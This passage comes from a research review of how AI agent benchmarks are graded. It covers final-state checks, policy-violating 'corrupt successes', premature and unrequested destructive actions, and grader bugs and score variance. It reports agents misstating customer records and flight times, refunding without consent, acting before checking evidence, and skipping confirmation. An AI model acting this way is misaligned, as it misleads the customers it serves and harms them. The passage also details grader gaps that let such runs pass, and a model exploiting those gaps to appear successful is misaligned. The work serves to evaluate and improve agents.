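Comparing text by meaning lets a checker accept wordings that nobody listed in advance. Agarwal and colleagues' checker accepts multi-word text if a small language model rates the two versions at least 0.85 out of 1 for similarity. "9 Elm Road" and "9 Elm Street" might well reach that threshold, so the checker could accept an action that sends a parcel to the wrong house. Even simple standardisation relies on assumptions. The same checker treats a timestamp ending in Z, which means universal time, as equal to one with no time zone. This is harmless for a date of birth, but it could let the checker accept a meeting booked several hours off.

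Zanoli and colleagues' format rules carry a similar risk. A grader that accepts both 0.0441 and 4.41 will do so even when the next program in the pipeline can use only one of them. If it accepts a zero for a missing value, any average calculated from the column may change. The engineers approved all 20 sampled columns, but a sample of that size could miss an error rate as high as 14%.

Ignoring a field is even more lenient. If the shop's grader ignores the cancellation reason, even "customer suspected of fraud" will pass. The grader's author has to decide whether anyone will read the field and act on it. A confirmation number that the simulator generates at random is safe to ignore, but a note on a customer's account usually isn't.

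Researchers working on graphical interfaces first relaxed exact matching by allowing extra steps between the reference steps. Tang and colleagues say this still rejected many correct runs because the reference contained only one path. Later benchmarks check a few states that every correct path should reach. *LlamaTouch* (2024) describes a task of emptying a shopping cart on Best Buy's website, in which the grader looks for two pieces of text on the final screen. The agent can empty the cart in any way, but the verdict depends on the website's exact wording. Conditions written for each task, such as the three in the shop example, involve the same trade-off.

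Whether a repair reduces the number of wrong verdicts depends partly on the agent. With p for the true share of correct runs and g for the share of incorrect runs that the grader passes, the share of wrong verdicts is

pf + (1 − p)g.

Suppose a repair to the grader cuts f, the share of correct runs it rejects, from 10% to 4%, but raises g, the share of incorrect runs it accepts, from 2% to 10%. For an agent that is correct 90% of the time, wrong verdicts fall from 9.2% to 4.6%. For one that is correct 30% of the time, they rise from 4.4% to 8.2%. As agents improve, false negatives account for more of the errors, so lenient grading becomes easier to justify by the total error rate. But that rate treats all errors as equally bad, and a shop may prefer to reject ten good runs rather than approve an agent that cancels the wrong order.

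### Grading the same runs both ways

None of these studies applies both exact match and a state check to the same full runs and compares the results with blind expert verdicts. Ma and colleagues compared matching rules with one another, and Agarwal and colleagues compared two AST checkers. Vaghasiya and colleagues used experts but examined only one official grader for each benchmark. Im's experiment came closest, with several graders and human labels on the same runs, but it didn't test a matcher that compared whole traces.

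The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Several models would attempt a large set of tasks in a simulator, and the researchers would save every trace. They would then grade each trace with the strict, in-order, any-order and subset modes. They would also replay each trace to compare the whole final state and to test that state against conditions written before anyone saw the runs. Experts would read the trace and the policy without seeing the reference or any grader's verdict.

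The experts would need to review runs on which the graders agree as well as those on which they differ. In the shop example, the strict match and the whole-state check both fail the run with the reworded reason, and both pass the agent that doesn't wait for the customer's agreement. Reviewing only the graders' disagreements would miss both errors. The study would also need many different tasks, because 400 runs of 20 tasks would mostly test the quality of 20 references. It should report f and g separately for each model, since a grader that is accurate on average can still favour models whose usual behaviour matches the reference.

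If f is around 10%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 correct runs, and estimating g takes a similar number of incorrect runs. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' study spent 89 hours on 496 runs, or about 11 minutes each. At that pace, the roughly 800 runs needed for both estimates would take about 144 hours.

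## What a correct final state fails to show

Some unacceptable runs leave the correct records, so grading by final state doesn't detect them. The table lists six ways this can happen in the shop. In the first row, the customer asks only about order 18, which has already shipped.

| What goes wrong | Variant of the shop example | Why the final state is right |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Policy forbids cancelling a shipped order. The agent looks nothing up and tells the customer that order 18 is cancelled. | The reference makes no changes either |
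| Guessing | The agent cancels order 18 without looking it up, because the customer says it is still pending | She happens to be right |
| Undoing damage | The agent cancels order 17 by mistake, then reinstates it | The record is back as it was, though the warehouse may have acted on the cancellation |
| Repeating or adding calls | The agent emails the customer the same notice three times | The simulator accepts each email without storing it |
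| Skipping confirmation | The agent changes both orders before the customer agrees | She would have agreed |
| Changing something the check doesn't read | The agent also switches off the shop's fraud alerts | That setting is in a file outside the database |

An agent that does nothing, guesses or skips confirmation reaches the right state by luck. If the customer had been mistaken or had changed her mind, the same behaviour would have left the wrong state. In the cases of the undone cancellation, the repeated emails and the fraud alerts, the harm may already have happened, but the compared records don't show it. A tester can expose luck by changing the circumstances, but has to check more of the state or the agent's calls to find hidden harm.

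### Policy violations in passing runs

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such passes "corrupt successes" and count them on τ-bench. Three models attempted each retail and airline task four times. GPT-5 judged the transcripts on six points: whether the agent followed policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A pass was clean only if the agent met all six.

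| Model | Tasks | Passed | Passed cleanly | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral beats Kimi on ordinary passes and loses to it on clean ones.

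In one run, an airline passenger falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The run passed because the database was unchanged, as in the reference. In another run, a passenger wanted his refund on a travel certificate. The system didn't allow this, so the agent put the money on his gift card without asking him. The agent had also told him that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. This run passed too, because the refund also went to the gift card in the reference.

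A third run passed by accident. The agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered the simulated customer a new booking, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. If it had, the database would have changed and the run would have failed.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline passes by hand and confirmed 124 of them. They didn't do the same for the passes that GPT-5 had cleared, so the number of missed violations is unknown. They also define a violation broadly. Of the 178 violations they counted in the flagged airline passes, 95 were false statements about policy or data, and only 50 were actions or decisions that breached policy. A false statement can do harm, as the wrong departure time shows, but the measure counts a trivial slip the same as an unauthorised payment.

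An even broader list of rules gives a higher figure. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check traces against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. Many breaches were minor. For example, the instructions prohibited writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which Claude did 449 times across 128 of its 140 runs. Others were serious, such as the seven times o4-mini changed accounts without the required identity check. The share of passing runs with a violation therefore depends heavily on which rules the researchers count.

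### Acting before checking

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a violation only when an agent changes data without first obtaining the information the policy requires. In its example, a passenger asks to cancel a flight she says she booked that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without checking the date. If she is telling the truth, the final state is correct despite the violation.

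Their method uses code that a language model wrote to enforce the airline's policy. For each call that changes data, they run this code to see what information the policy requires, then search the earlier part of the trace for a call to any tool that returned it. Across six models on a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks, 8% to 17% of the runs that changed data reached the right state without a required lookup. Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status. The researchers had added a tool for this check to the benchmark, though a flight search could also satisfy the requirement.

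Two later papers apply the measure to individual calls. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports rates of 14.7% to 33.8% for three agents without added safeguards. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a standard agent had not made a required lookup for 25.4% of the data-changing calls in its passing airline runs and 47.6% in its passing shop runs. One run can contain several such calls, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 8% to 17%.

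Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a whole benchmark, SafeActBench, around evidence. It has 656 cases in fields such as customer service, healthcare and smart homes. For each consequential call a, the case's author lists the facts R(a) that the agent must establish beforehand:

a is supported if and only if every r in R(a) is established before a.

A ledger records each fact with its source and the thing it describes. An agent that has read that charge C1 was for $49.99 can't use that fact to support refunding charge C2, even if both charges were for the same amount. The agent can gather the facts in any order and by any valid route, and code does the grading.

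The researchers tested five models, each with two harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). In the 131 cases that called for one action, 37% to 67% of the runs in which the agent acted had it acting before it had all the evidence. In nine of the ten setups, at least 93% of runs succeeded when the agent finished investigating before it acted, so most of the difficulty was in the investigation. Some of the premature actions were incorrect and would fail a state check, so the rate of premature action is not the check's false-positive rate. In the 175 cases where the agent should investigate and then change nothing, it stopped too early in 22% to 63% of runs, all of which would pass a check that required only an unchanged database.

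Agents often acted even when the evidence was unavailable. Lin and colleagues took 43 of the one-action cases and hid a record that the decision depended on. In three of the setups, agents still acted in 47% to 54% of runs. Hiding the record lowered the chance of acting by 37 to 45 percentage points, while changing a record to contradict the action lowered it by 55 to 70 points.

### CAREFUL-Bench and unrequested destructive calls

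Evidence rules don't catch an agent that looks everything up and then takes an extra action. CAREFUL-Bench tests for this by labelling what each BFCL function does. None of the descriptions of the 128 functions in BFCL's longer conversations mentions deleting, sending or paying, so Kovalenko and Redchych worked out each function's effects in three steps.

1. They ran each function in BFCL's simulators from many states and compared the state before and after. A function that changed something is a write. A write is idempotent if an immediate repeat changes nothing more. Cancelling an order is idempotent, for example, because the second attempt fails harmlessly. They found 49 writes, 16 of them not idempotent.
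2. Four annotators (the two authors and two Claude models) marked the destructive writes, which here include physical actions such as braking a car. They agreed on 38 of the 49, with a kappa of 0.75. Their disagreements included whether overwriting a file counts as deletion. A function counted as destructive if any annotator thought so, which gave 24.
3. A scorer replays the calls from a logged run and counts destructive calls beyond those in the reference, as well as repeats of writes that are not idempotent. A conversation succeeds under the new score only if it passes BFCL's check and contains neither.

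No language model judges the runs. In a test on BFCL's 800 reference traces, the replay reproduced the benchmark's results. The table shows five models' scores on the basic category, which contains 200 conversations.

| Model | BFCL score | Score with effect rules | Extra destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
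| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 open models, even though the leader loses 14.5 points and falls behind both a smaller model from the same family and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A rank correlation can stay this high when the leader changes, because most of the other models keep their positions. The losses are larger on tasks that withhold a function the agent needs, where models often call a destructive function instead. On these tasks, xLAM-2-3B falls from 57.5% to 36.0%.

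The rules probably also reject some good work. They count any destructive call that the reference doesn't make as extra, so a reasonable alternative method can count against the agent. The totals also depend on the labels. Claude Haiku 5.5 has 70 extra destructive calls under one annotator's labels and 201 under the final ones. The leader's drop depends less on the labels, staying between 14.0 and 14.5 points under every set the researchers tried.

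Another problem is that 322 of BFCL's 734 basic reference turns include an unconfirmed destructive call. This isn't always wrong, since a user who asks an agent to delete a file may not want to be asked again. But an agent that does ask will fail the turn, because the scripted user never answers. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who replies yes or no, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average. Even then, no model completed more than six of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call while getting confirmation for every such call. Models mostly asked for missing details, not for permission. The new protocol changed only the user's replies and didn't tell the agents to ask first. In another test, adding the effect labels to the function descriptions made no measurable difference to any of eight models.

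### The parallel in text-to-SQL

Researchers who test text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions into database queries, have faced the problem of lucky passes for years. Comparing a system's query with a reference query rejects correct alternatives, so graders began to run both queries and compare the results. That lets through wrong queries that happen to give the right answer. If the reference finds people aged 34 or over and the system's query finds people over 34, both return the same results on any database where nobody is 34. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that many wrong queries return nothing when a database has little data, so they match a reference that also returns nothing. This is similar to an agent passing by doing nothing.

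Write [q]_w for the result of query q on database w. A query q is equivalent to the reference g if

[q]_w = [g]_w for every possible database w.

No program can decide, for every pair of SQL queries, whether the two return the same results on all possible databases. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, approximate this check by comparing the queries' results on a small set of well-chosen databases.

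1. They create "neighbours" of the reference by changing one thing at a time, such as a number, a comparison sign or a column name. Each reference has 94 neighbours on average.
2. They generate 1,000 random databases for each database structure, adding values from the reference and values close to them, such as ages of 34 and 35.
3. They keep a database only if it distinguishes the reference from a neighbour that the databases kept so far don't.

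This left an average of 42 databases per query, which together distinguished more than 99% of the neighbours. Zhong and colleagues then regraded 21 systems. Testing on the single original database had wrongly passed 6.5% of queries on average, and 11% of the hardest ones. A matcher that compared the queries' clauses had wrongly rejected 2.6% on average and 8.1% in the worst case. The researchers calculated these rates by treating the test suite's verdicts as correct. They checked 100 queries that the suite accepted and the matcher rejected, and the suite was right every time.

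Single-database tests still inflate scores. *SynSQL* (2026) reports that testing on several databases lowers accuracy on BIRD, a widely used benchmark, by 6% to 9%, while the rankings stay mostly stable. *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to search for a database on which a passing query and the reference give different results. In one case, the results differed because the reference was wrong.

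More demanding tests can also reject correct work. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) found that one method, which prompts a language model to invent counterexamples, rejected about 32% of correct queries. Zhong and colleagues warn about databases that could never exist, such as one in which the team with the higher score is recorded as the loser. A sensible query could fail on such a database.

### Varying an agent's starting state

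For an agent, the starting state s₀ corresponds to the database. Suppose the shop allows a cancellation only if the order belongs to the customer, is still pending and was placed that day. The tester could write one starting state in which all three conditions hold and three more in which a different condition fails each time. With k such conditions, k + 1 starting states are enough to expose an agent that always ignores any one of them. An agent that believes the customer without checking the order would pass the original test but fail a version in which she placed the order last week, unless the cancellation tool enforced the rule itself.

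The simulated customer can vary too. When the assistant reads the changes back, she could say she wants to keep order 18 after all. An agent that had already cancelled it would then leave the wrong state. Pairing each task that needs no change with one that does would catch agents that always do nothing. Varied circumstances would help expose all the lucky passes in the shop table. They wouldn't expose the reinstated order, the repeated emails or the fraud alerts, because those runs leave the compared records correct whatever the starting state.

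Unlike a SQL query, an agent's trace can't be rerun unchanged on another database, because different results might have led the agent to make different calls. Each new starting state needs a new run, which tests how the agent tends to behave instead of regrading the original run. If an agent skips a lookup in one run out of ten, the tester needs 22 runs from a starting state that exposes the mistake for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Lin and colleagues' hidden and contradicted records are a small version of this approach, and they show that changing one fact can reveal a lot about an agent.

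### The defence of outcome checks

The main argument against checking the path is that it can again reject valid variation. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a request for a product description in which the rules allow only a direct lookup. An agent searches the catalogue first and then gives the correct description. Whether the extra search matters depends on the business, so the tool leaves that decision to the workflow's owner. Sharma and colleagues ask a similar question about an agent that does a simple sum correctly without the calculator it was told to use. Kovalenko and Redchych decided against requiring a lookup before every write because BFCL's own references would fail on tasks where the users already supply every value.

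Path rules can also be faulty. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write the code that searches a trace for equivalent lookups. One version matched the hand labels exactly, but the other missed many valid lookups and so reported violations in 17% and 20% of two agents' runs, when the true figure for both was 7%. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rules that block calls, reports that most of its rules were defective without automatic checks. It also replays the rules over recorded passing runs to see which calls they would have refused. A refusal is a useful warning sign, but someone still has to decide whether it is a false alarm or a violation that the state check missed.

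Sometimes checking more than the goal reveals no further violations. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) graded 30 completed runs in two ways: by the goal alone, and by a full set of obligations that could include moving money exactly once and changing only the authorised order. Both methods passed 23 runs. The only difference was that five failures became "unresolved" because the agent had never received a reply it needed. The sample is small and covers only three kinds of task, so it can't show that such violations are rare.

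Recording more state would also answer some objections to outcome checks. If the shop's simulator stored every email and kept a permanent log of cancellations, a state check could find the repeated notices and the cancellation of order 17. But a check that compared the whole log with a reference would, like Gaia2, also fail agents that correct their own mistakes. The test's author would do better to write conditions for the entries that matter.

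### Checking the path without fixing a trace

Some requirements on an agent's steps apply however it does the task. A grader can check these without prescribing the full sequence of calls.

| Fact to check | Rule for the shop |
|---|---|
| The evidence came first | Before any change to an order, a call returned that order's status |
| No unrequested destructive calls | The agent cancelled no order except 18 |
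| No harmful repeats | The agent sent no email twice |
| Values came from a valid source | The order numbers came from the customer or an earlier result |
| Agreement came first | The customer agreed to the changes before the agent made them |

All six correct orderings of the shop's calls satisfy these rules if the customer agrees first, and so do runs with extra lookups.

Lin and colleagues tested whether their evidence rules were this flexible. The grader accepted all 395 runs with an added lookup and all 132 with independent actions swapped. It rejected all 50 runs in which the evidence was out of date or described the wrong thing. An earlier version had rejected four valid routes because it handled dates incorrectly. Reviewers also judged 300 actions from real runs and disagreed with the grader on five. These are good results, but the researchers were testing their own benchmark. The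 rules also took work to write because each case needed its own list of required facts. Before discussion, two annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a fact was necessary.

Agreement is harder to check because the agent's question and the customer's answer are free text. Kovalenko and Redchych detect questions by searching every sentence of a message for a question mark or a phrase such as "please confirm". If they had searched only the last sentence, they would have detected questions in 16 of Claude Haiku 5.5's turns instead of 143, because the model usually adds a closing remark. The shop could avoid this problem by having the customer press a button to agree. The trace would then record the agreement as an event, and the grader would only have to check that it came before the changes.

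## Whether the same run gets the same score twice

A benchmark score can change even when the agent has not. Calling a score reproducible can mean that a saved trace gets the same verdict when regraded, that the same agent gets a similar score when it repeats the tasks, or that scores from different releases of a benchmark are comparable. An evaluation can be reproducible in one of these senses but not in another.

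Let ρ be a saved trace, v the version of the grader and its references, and w anything else the grader reads, such as a live database, the clock or another model's output. The verdict is

V = G(ρ, v, w).

Grading the trace again keeps ρ and v fixed, so only w can change the verdict. Running the agent again produces a new ρ, and a new release changes v.

### Grading a saved trace again

An exact matcher uses only the trace and the reference, so scoring the same trace against the same reference always gives the same verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

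A state check is just as repeatable as an exact-match check if someone saved the final database with the trace. Otherwise the grader has to rebuild the state by replaying the agent's calls, and the simulator may not behave as it did during the run.

| Source of change | What could happen in the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Changes from an earlier run are still in the database | Start every replay from a new copy of s₀ |
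| Clock | Policy allows cancellation only on the day of the order, so a replay a week later refuses it | Set the simulator's clock to the recorded time |
| Random values | The cancellation gets a new random confirmation number, which changes the hash | Reuse the random seed, or leave the number out of the comparison |
| Errors | `cancel_order` cancels the order and then reports a failure | Make each tool undo its changes before it reports an error |

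τ²-bench avoids leftover changes by replaying the agent's calls and the reference calls in separate new environments. But Chen cites users' reports of trouble with clocks and errors. Some results depend on the time, so a replay returns different text. Some tools save a change before reporting an error and others report the error first, which can make a strict replay fail. A lenient replay carries on, and may credit the agent with a state it never produced.

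### The side effect in τ-bench's grader

The bug in Chen's study, described earlier, was that τ-bench's grader leaves the reference state s* in the agent's database. The first score is correct, and the benchmark's own runner uses only that one, but Chen's program recorded a second. Under the second score, an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would pass the database check on any task.

Chen couldn't regenerate the 4,320 runs, because the models' provider offered neither fixed random seeds nor permanent model versions. But Chen could rebuild each final database from the recorded calls. The result changed from pass to fail for 1,244 runs, and none changed from fail to pass.

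| Agent | Original success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% |

Two results give good reason to trust the replay. All 33,402 tool results matched the recorded ones character for character, and the 137 runs that had stopped at the step limit and never reached the faulty code all kept their original verdicts. The corrected scores may still be slightly generous, because Chen did not change the check on the agent's messages, which accepts a required number that appears inside a longer one.

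The correction also changed the comparison between agents. DeepSeek originally led by 0.3 points, which is too small a difference to mean anything. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus is clearly ahead of DeepSeek by 8.8 points, and Qwen3.8-Max by 7.6. The 1.2-point difference between the two Qwen models is also too small to mean anything.

Grading a run twice and comparing the verdicts may not reveal such a bug, because both verdicts will be a pass if the agent solved the task. In Chen's tests with planted faults, a check that compared only the two verdicts caught none of the 57 faulty combinations. Comparing the environment before and after grading is more reliable.

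### Runs that the grader never scored

The reference calls also ended up in the agents' records, because τ-bench adds every call it runs to a list of actions, including the calls the grader makes to work out s*. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found these calls in the archives of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard that runs many agents on shared software and publishes their traces. Of 2,334 airline records, 68% contained the grader's calls as if they were the agent's. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the full reference solution. A subset matcher would pass all 58, so exact matching is reliable only when the trace is accurate.

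Liu also found that many runs had never reached the grader. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both the Tool-Calling harness, written for this benchmark, and the Generalist harness, meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader might conclude that making an agent general-purpose greatly lowers its score.

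τ-bench's grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's runs but only 51% of the Generalist agent's. τ-bench calculates a score only when the agent calls a tool that ends the session, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited. Often the customer didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader didn't run and HAL recorded the run as a failure.

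When Liu replayed the ungraded runs and applied the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, turning the gap into a tie. The replay probably didn't inflate the success rate. On Generalist runs that already had a grade, it matched that grade 84% of the time, and nearly all the mismatches were runs that had originally passed but failed on replay.

Most of the gain came from tasks that required no change to the database, which even an agent that did nothing would pass. On tasks that required a change, Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%. The new passes there are more convincing, because in all 23 newly passed runs the agent's own calls included the required change. The regrading shows that HAL had treated the two harnesses unequally, but it is weaker evidence that they are equally capable. Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, mostly by margins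 too small to be conclusive.

Few evaluations let a reader see whether grades are missing. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found that none reported the number of failed, broken or skipped runs beside the score. Of the 51 scoring routines they checked, 31 dropped such runs without showing how many, 11 included them in the score, and 9 recorded them elsewhere.

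The choice of how to count missing answers affects scores even when it is deliberate. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix 500 reported problems in open-source software, one agent based on GPT-4o submitted nothing on 50 tasks, and another based on the same model submitted nothing on 4. The gap between their scores is 15.6 points if missing answers count as failures and 13.3 points if they are excluded.

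### Model judges on saved traces

When a language model is the judge, its own random choices can change the score. *AURA-Eval*, a 2026 test of how agents handle risk, gave three judges the same samples three times each, with the temperature (the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words) at 0. A judge's three verdicts all matched for 86.6% to 98.8% of samples, depending on the judge and the question.

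Averaging partly cancels out the variation in individual verdicts. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, judged the same 77 saved runs five times and got totals between 85.5% and 86.3%. The design of the judge also affects how much scores vary. For a single saved trace, the standard deviation of the score averaged 1.4 points with the benchmark's full procedure and 4.5 points when one prompt did all the judging.

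ToolBench, an older benchmark, had a very unreliable judge. Its tasks called thousands of real online services, and it used GPT-3.5 to judge both whether each task was solvable and whether the agent had solved it. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the evaluation six times on the same 200 tasks, and the number judged solvable ranged from 116 to 168. ToolBench counted an "unsolvable" task as a pass whatever the agent did, and settled some uncertain cases at random. In one evaluation the official pass rate was 50.5%, although GPT-3.5 judged that only 17 of the 200 answers had solved the task.

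A stable judge can still be wrong. The judge in Im's experiment was highly consistent but missed nearly all the forbidden changes.

### Running the agent again

A new run adds the agent's own variation. Let pᵢ be the chance that an agent passes task i. If the results of the N tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the score between runs is

σ = (1/N) √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), summed over all N tasks.

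Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add nothing to σ. For a given average pᵢ, σ is largest when every task has the same pᵢ.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement of this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 task runs in all. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Unit tests graded the runs, so most of the variation probably came from the agents.

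Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make scores repeatable. The software that runs a model groups requests together and rounds numbers in ways that vary, which can change a word. In an agent's run, one different word can lead to a different command, a different result and eventually a different approach. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% with one harness. Temperature 0 also lowered the average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% at its recommended setting to 20.4%.

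Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

runs of the whole benchmark. With σ = 1.5 points, this comes to 9 runs for a 2-point difference and 4 runs for a 3-point difference. The formula covers only variation between runs on the same tasks. A different set of tasks might favour the other agent.

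Larger differences between agents are easier to detect. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times on each task. Each agent's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents with similar scores changed places.

LiveMCPBench is an extreme case. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran its 95 tasks 23 times with the same settings, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. By the formula above, if the task results were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points, and it would be that high only if the agent had the same 69.4% chance on every task. With 23 runs, the measured standard deviation could be off by about 0.8 points, so it is compatible with that limit. But a value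 this high means that either very few tasks had a dependable result, or something shifted many results together in some runs.

Both the agent and the grader contributed to the 18.9-point range. The agent produced new traces each time. For each task, a language model also wrote a new list of criteria, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the run against them, so the same behaviour could face stricter criteria in one evaluation than in another. The benchmark has criteria written by people, but uses them only if the language model fails to produce a list. To separate the causes, Vaghasiya and colleagues suggest judging the same saved traces repeatedly, once with fixed criteria and once with new ones. Until someone does this, the range measures the whole evaluation's instability, not just the judge's.

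*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times on each of 32 combinations of a task and a type of user. The agent passed the formal checks every time on 15 combinations, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. These checks accounted for 60.5% of the variation in the overall score, so the agent's inconsistency mattered more than the judge's. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 on a 100-point scale, which shows that a steady total can hide a lot of change in individual tasks.

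A repeated run must also keep the agent's instructions and tools the same. When Chen translated only τ-bench's tool descriptions into Chinese, success rose by 9.6 points. The two sets of runs took place at different times, so a change in the models might explain part of the gain.

### Defects in the test environment

Terminal-Bench gives agents practical command-line jobs, such as repairing a code repository or training a small model. Each of its 89 tasks has its own software environment, time limit and memory limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Z.ai repaired these environments without changing the tasks' instructions. One fix installed a utility whose absence had crashed the agent. Another limited the number of processor cores visible to a task, because building its software on all of them at once used up the memory. Claude Opus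 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9% after the repairs.

Some of that gain could be chance. With 89 tasks and a success rate of about 55%, the standard deviation of a single run could be as high as 5.3 points. But the defects did make an agent look less capable for reasons unrelated to its ability.

Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some tasks had more than one problem. In 16, the instructions didn't match the grader. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since its release. Eight had problems with the environment or its limits. Across all the agents tested, success on one programming task rose from 5% to 80% after a change to its tests.

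A broken environment can also raise a score. In a task about page layout, a faulty build left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong output. The success rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

Time limits are another part of the environment. More than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with the benchmark's standard one. Most of that gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long, so Codex's advantage was mainly speed. A score with a tight limit may therefore depend on how quickly the model's provider responds that day.

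### Live services and StableToolBench

Using real online services makes a test realistic, but the services change. Guo and colleagues repeated some of ToolBench's published experiments months after its release. With one search method, the model ToolLLaMA's pass rate on one group of tasks fell from 57% to 34%. The researchers also tried 16,464 of the benchmark's service functions, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. The failure rate overstates how many services had disappeared, because 4,247 of the failures came from errors in the benchmark's copies of the documentation.

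Their replacement, StableToolBench, answers each call as follows:

1. It looks for a saved response to the same function with the same arguments.
2. If there is none, it calls the real service.
3. If the service is unavailable, GPT-4 Turbo reads the documentation and up to five saved examples, then makes up a response.
4. It saves whatever response it returned, so the same call gets the same answer next time.

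The researchers tested this by disabling half of the working tools. Scores fell sharply in the original ToolBench but stayed within the usual variation in StableToolBench. For example, GPT-3.5 with the simplest method scored 49.1% in StableToolBench with all the tools working and 49.0% with half disabled. Saved responses covered 76% to 97% of calls. Coverage was lowest for newer models whose calls the researchers had not collected beforehand.

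This repeatability makes the benchmark less realistic. If an agent asks for today's weather, the simulator only has to generate a plausible temperature, so the benchmark can test whether the agent uses the response sensibly, but not whether its answer is true. Saved responses also don't reflect earlier actions. If the shop worked this way, `get_order(18)` would still return "pending" after the agent had cancelled the order. Saved responses are acceptable for looking up information, but they would make a state check meaningless.

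The simulator can also change. Guo and colleagues warned that OpenAI might update GPT-4, and they hoped to replace it with an open model whose version they could fix. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) does this with a model trained on the saved calls. Kutschka and Geiger still used the original design for their 2026 comparison of data formats, with GPT-4 judging some agents and a DeepSeek model judging the rest. Each agent kept the same judge throughout, so comparisons between formats are fair, but those between agents with different judges are less so.

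*EverydayBench* checks agents' claims against live web pages. Saved runs scored lower when they were judged again after 20 and 30 days, because some of their claims were no longer true. New runs showed no such decline. This is a fair result for a user who wants current information, but a saved score needs a date, and two agents need to be judged at about the same time for their scores to be comparable.

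### Comparing scores from different releases

Benchmark developers sometimes regrade old traces with a new grader so that old and new scores are comparable. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, using four versions of its software.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect on saved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced fixes to the grader | No pass became a failure, but one model rose from ninth to joint fifth |
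| Airline | New criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
| Telephone support | The grader misread how four files had been recorded | The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking fixes were an improvement. The developers published the scores from before and after, and had warned that results were not comparable across the release. For the airline tasks, they listed the changes but gave no such warning. The new criteria reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although neither model's actions had changed.

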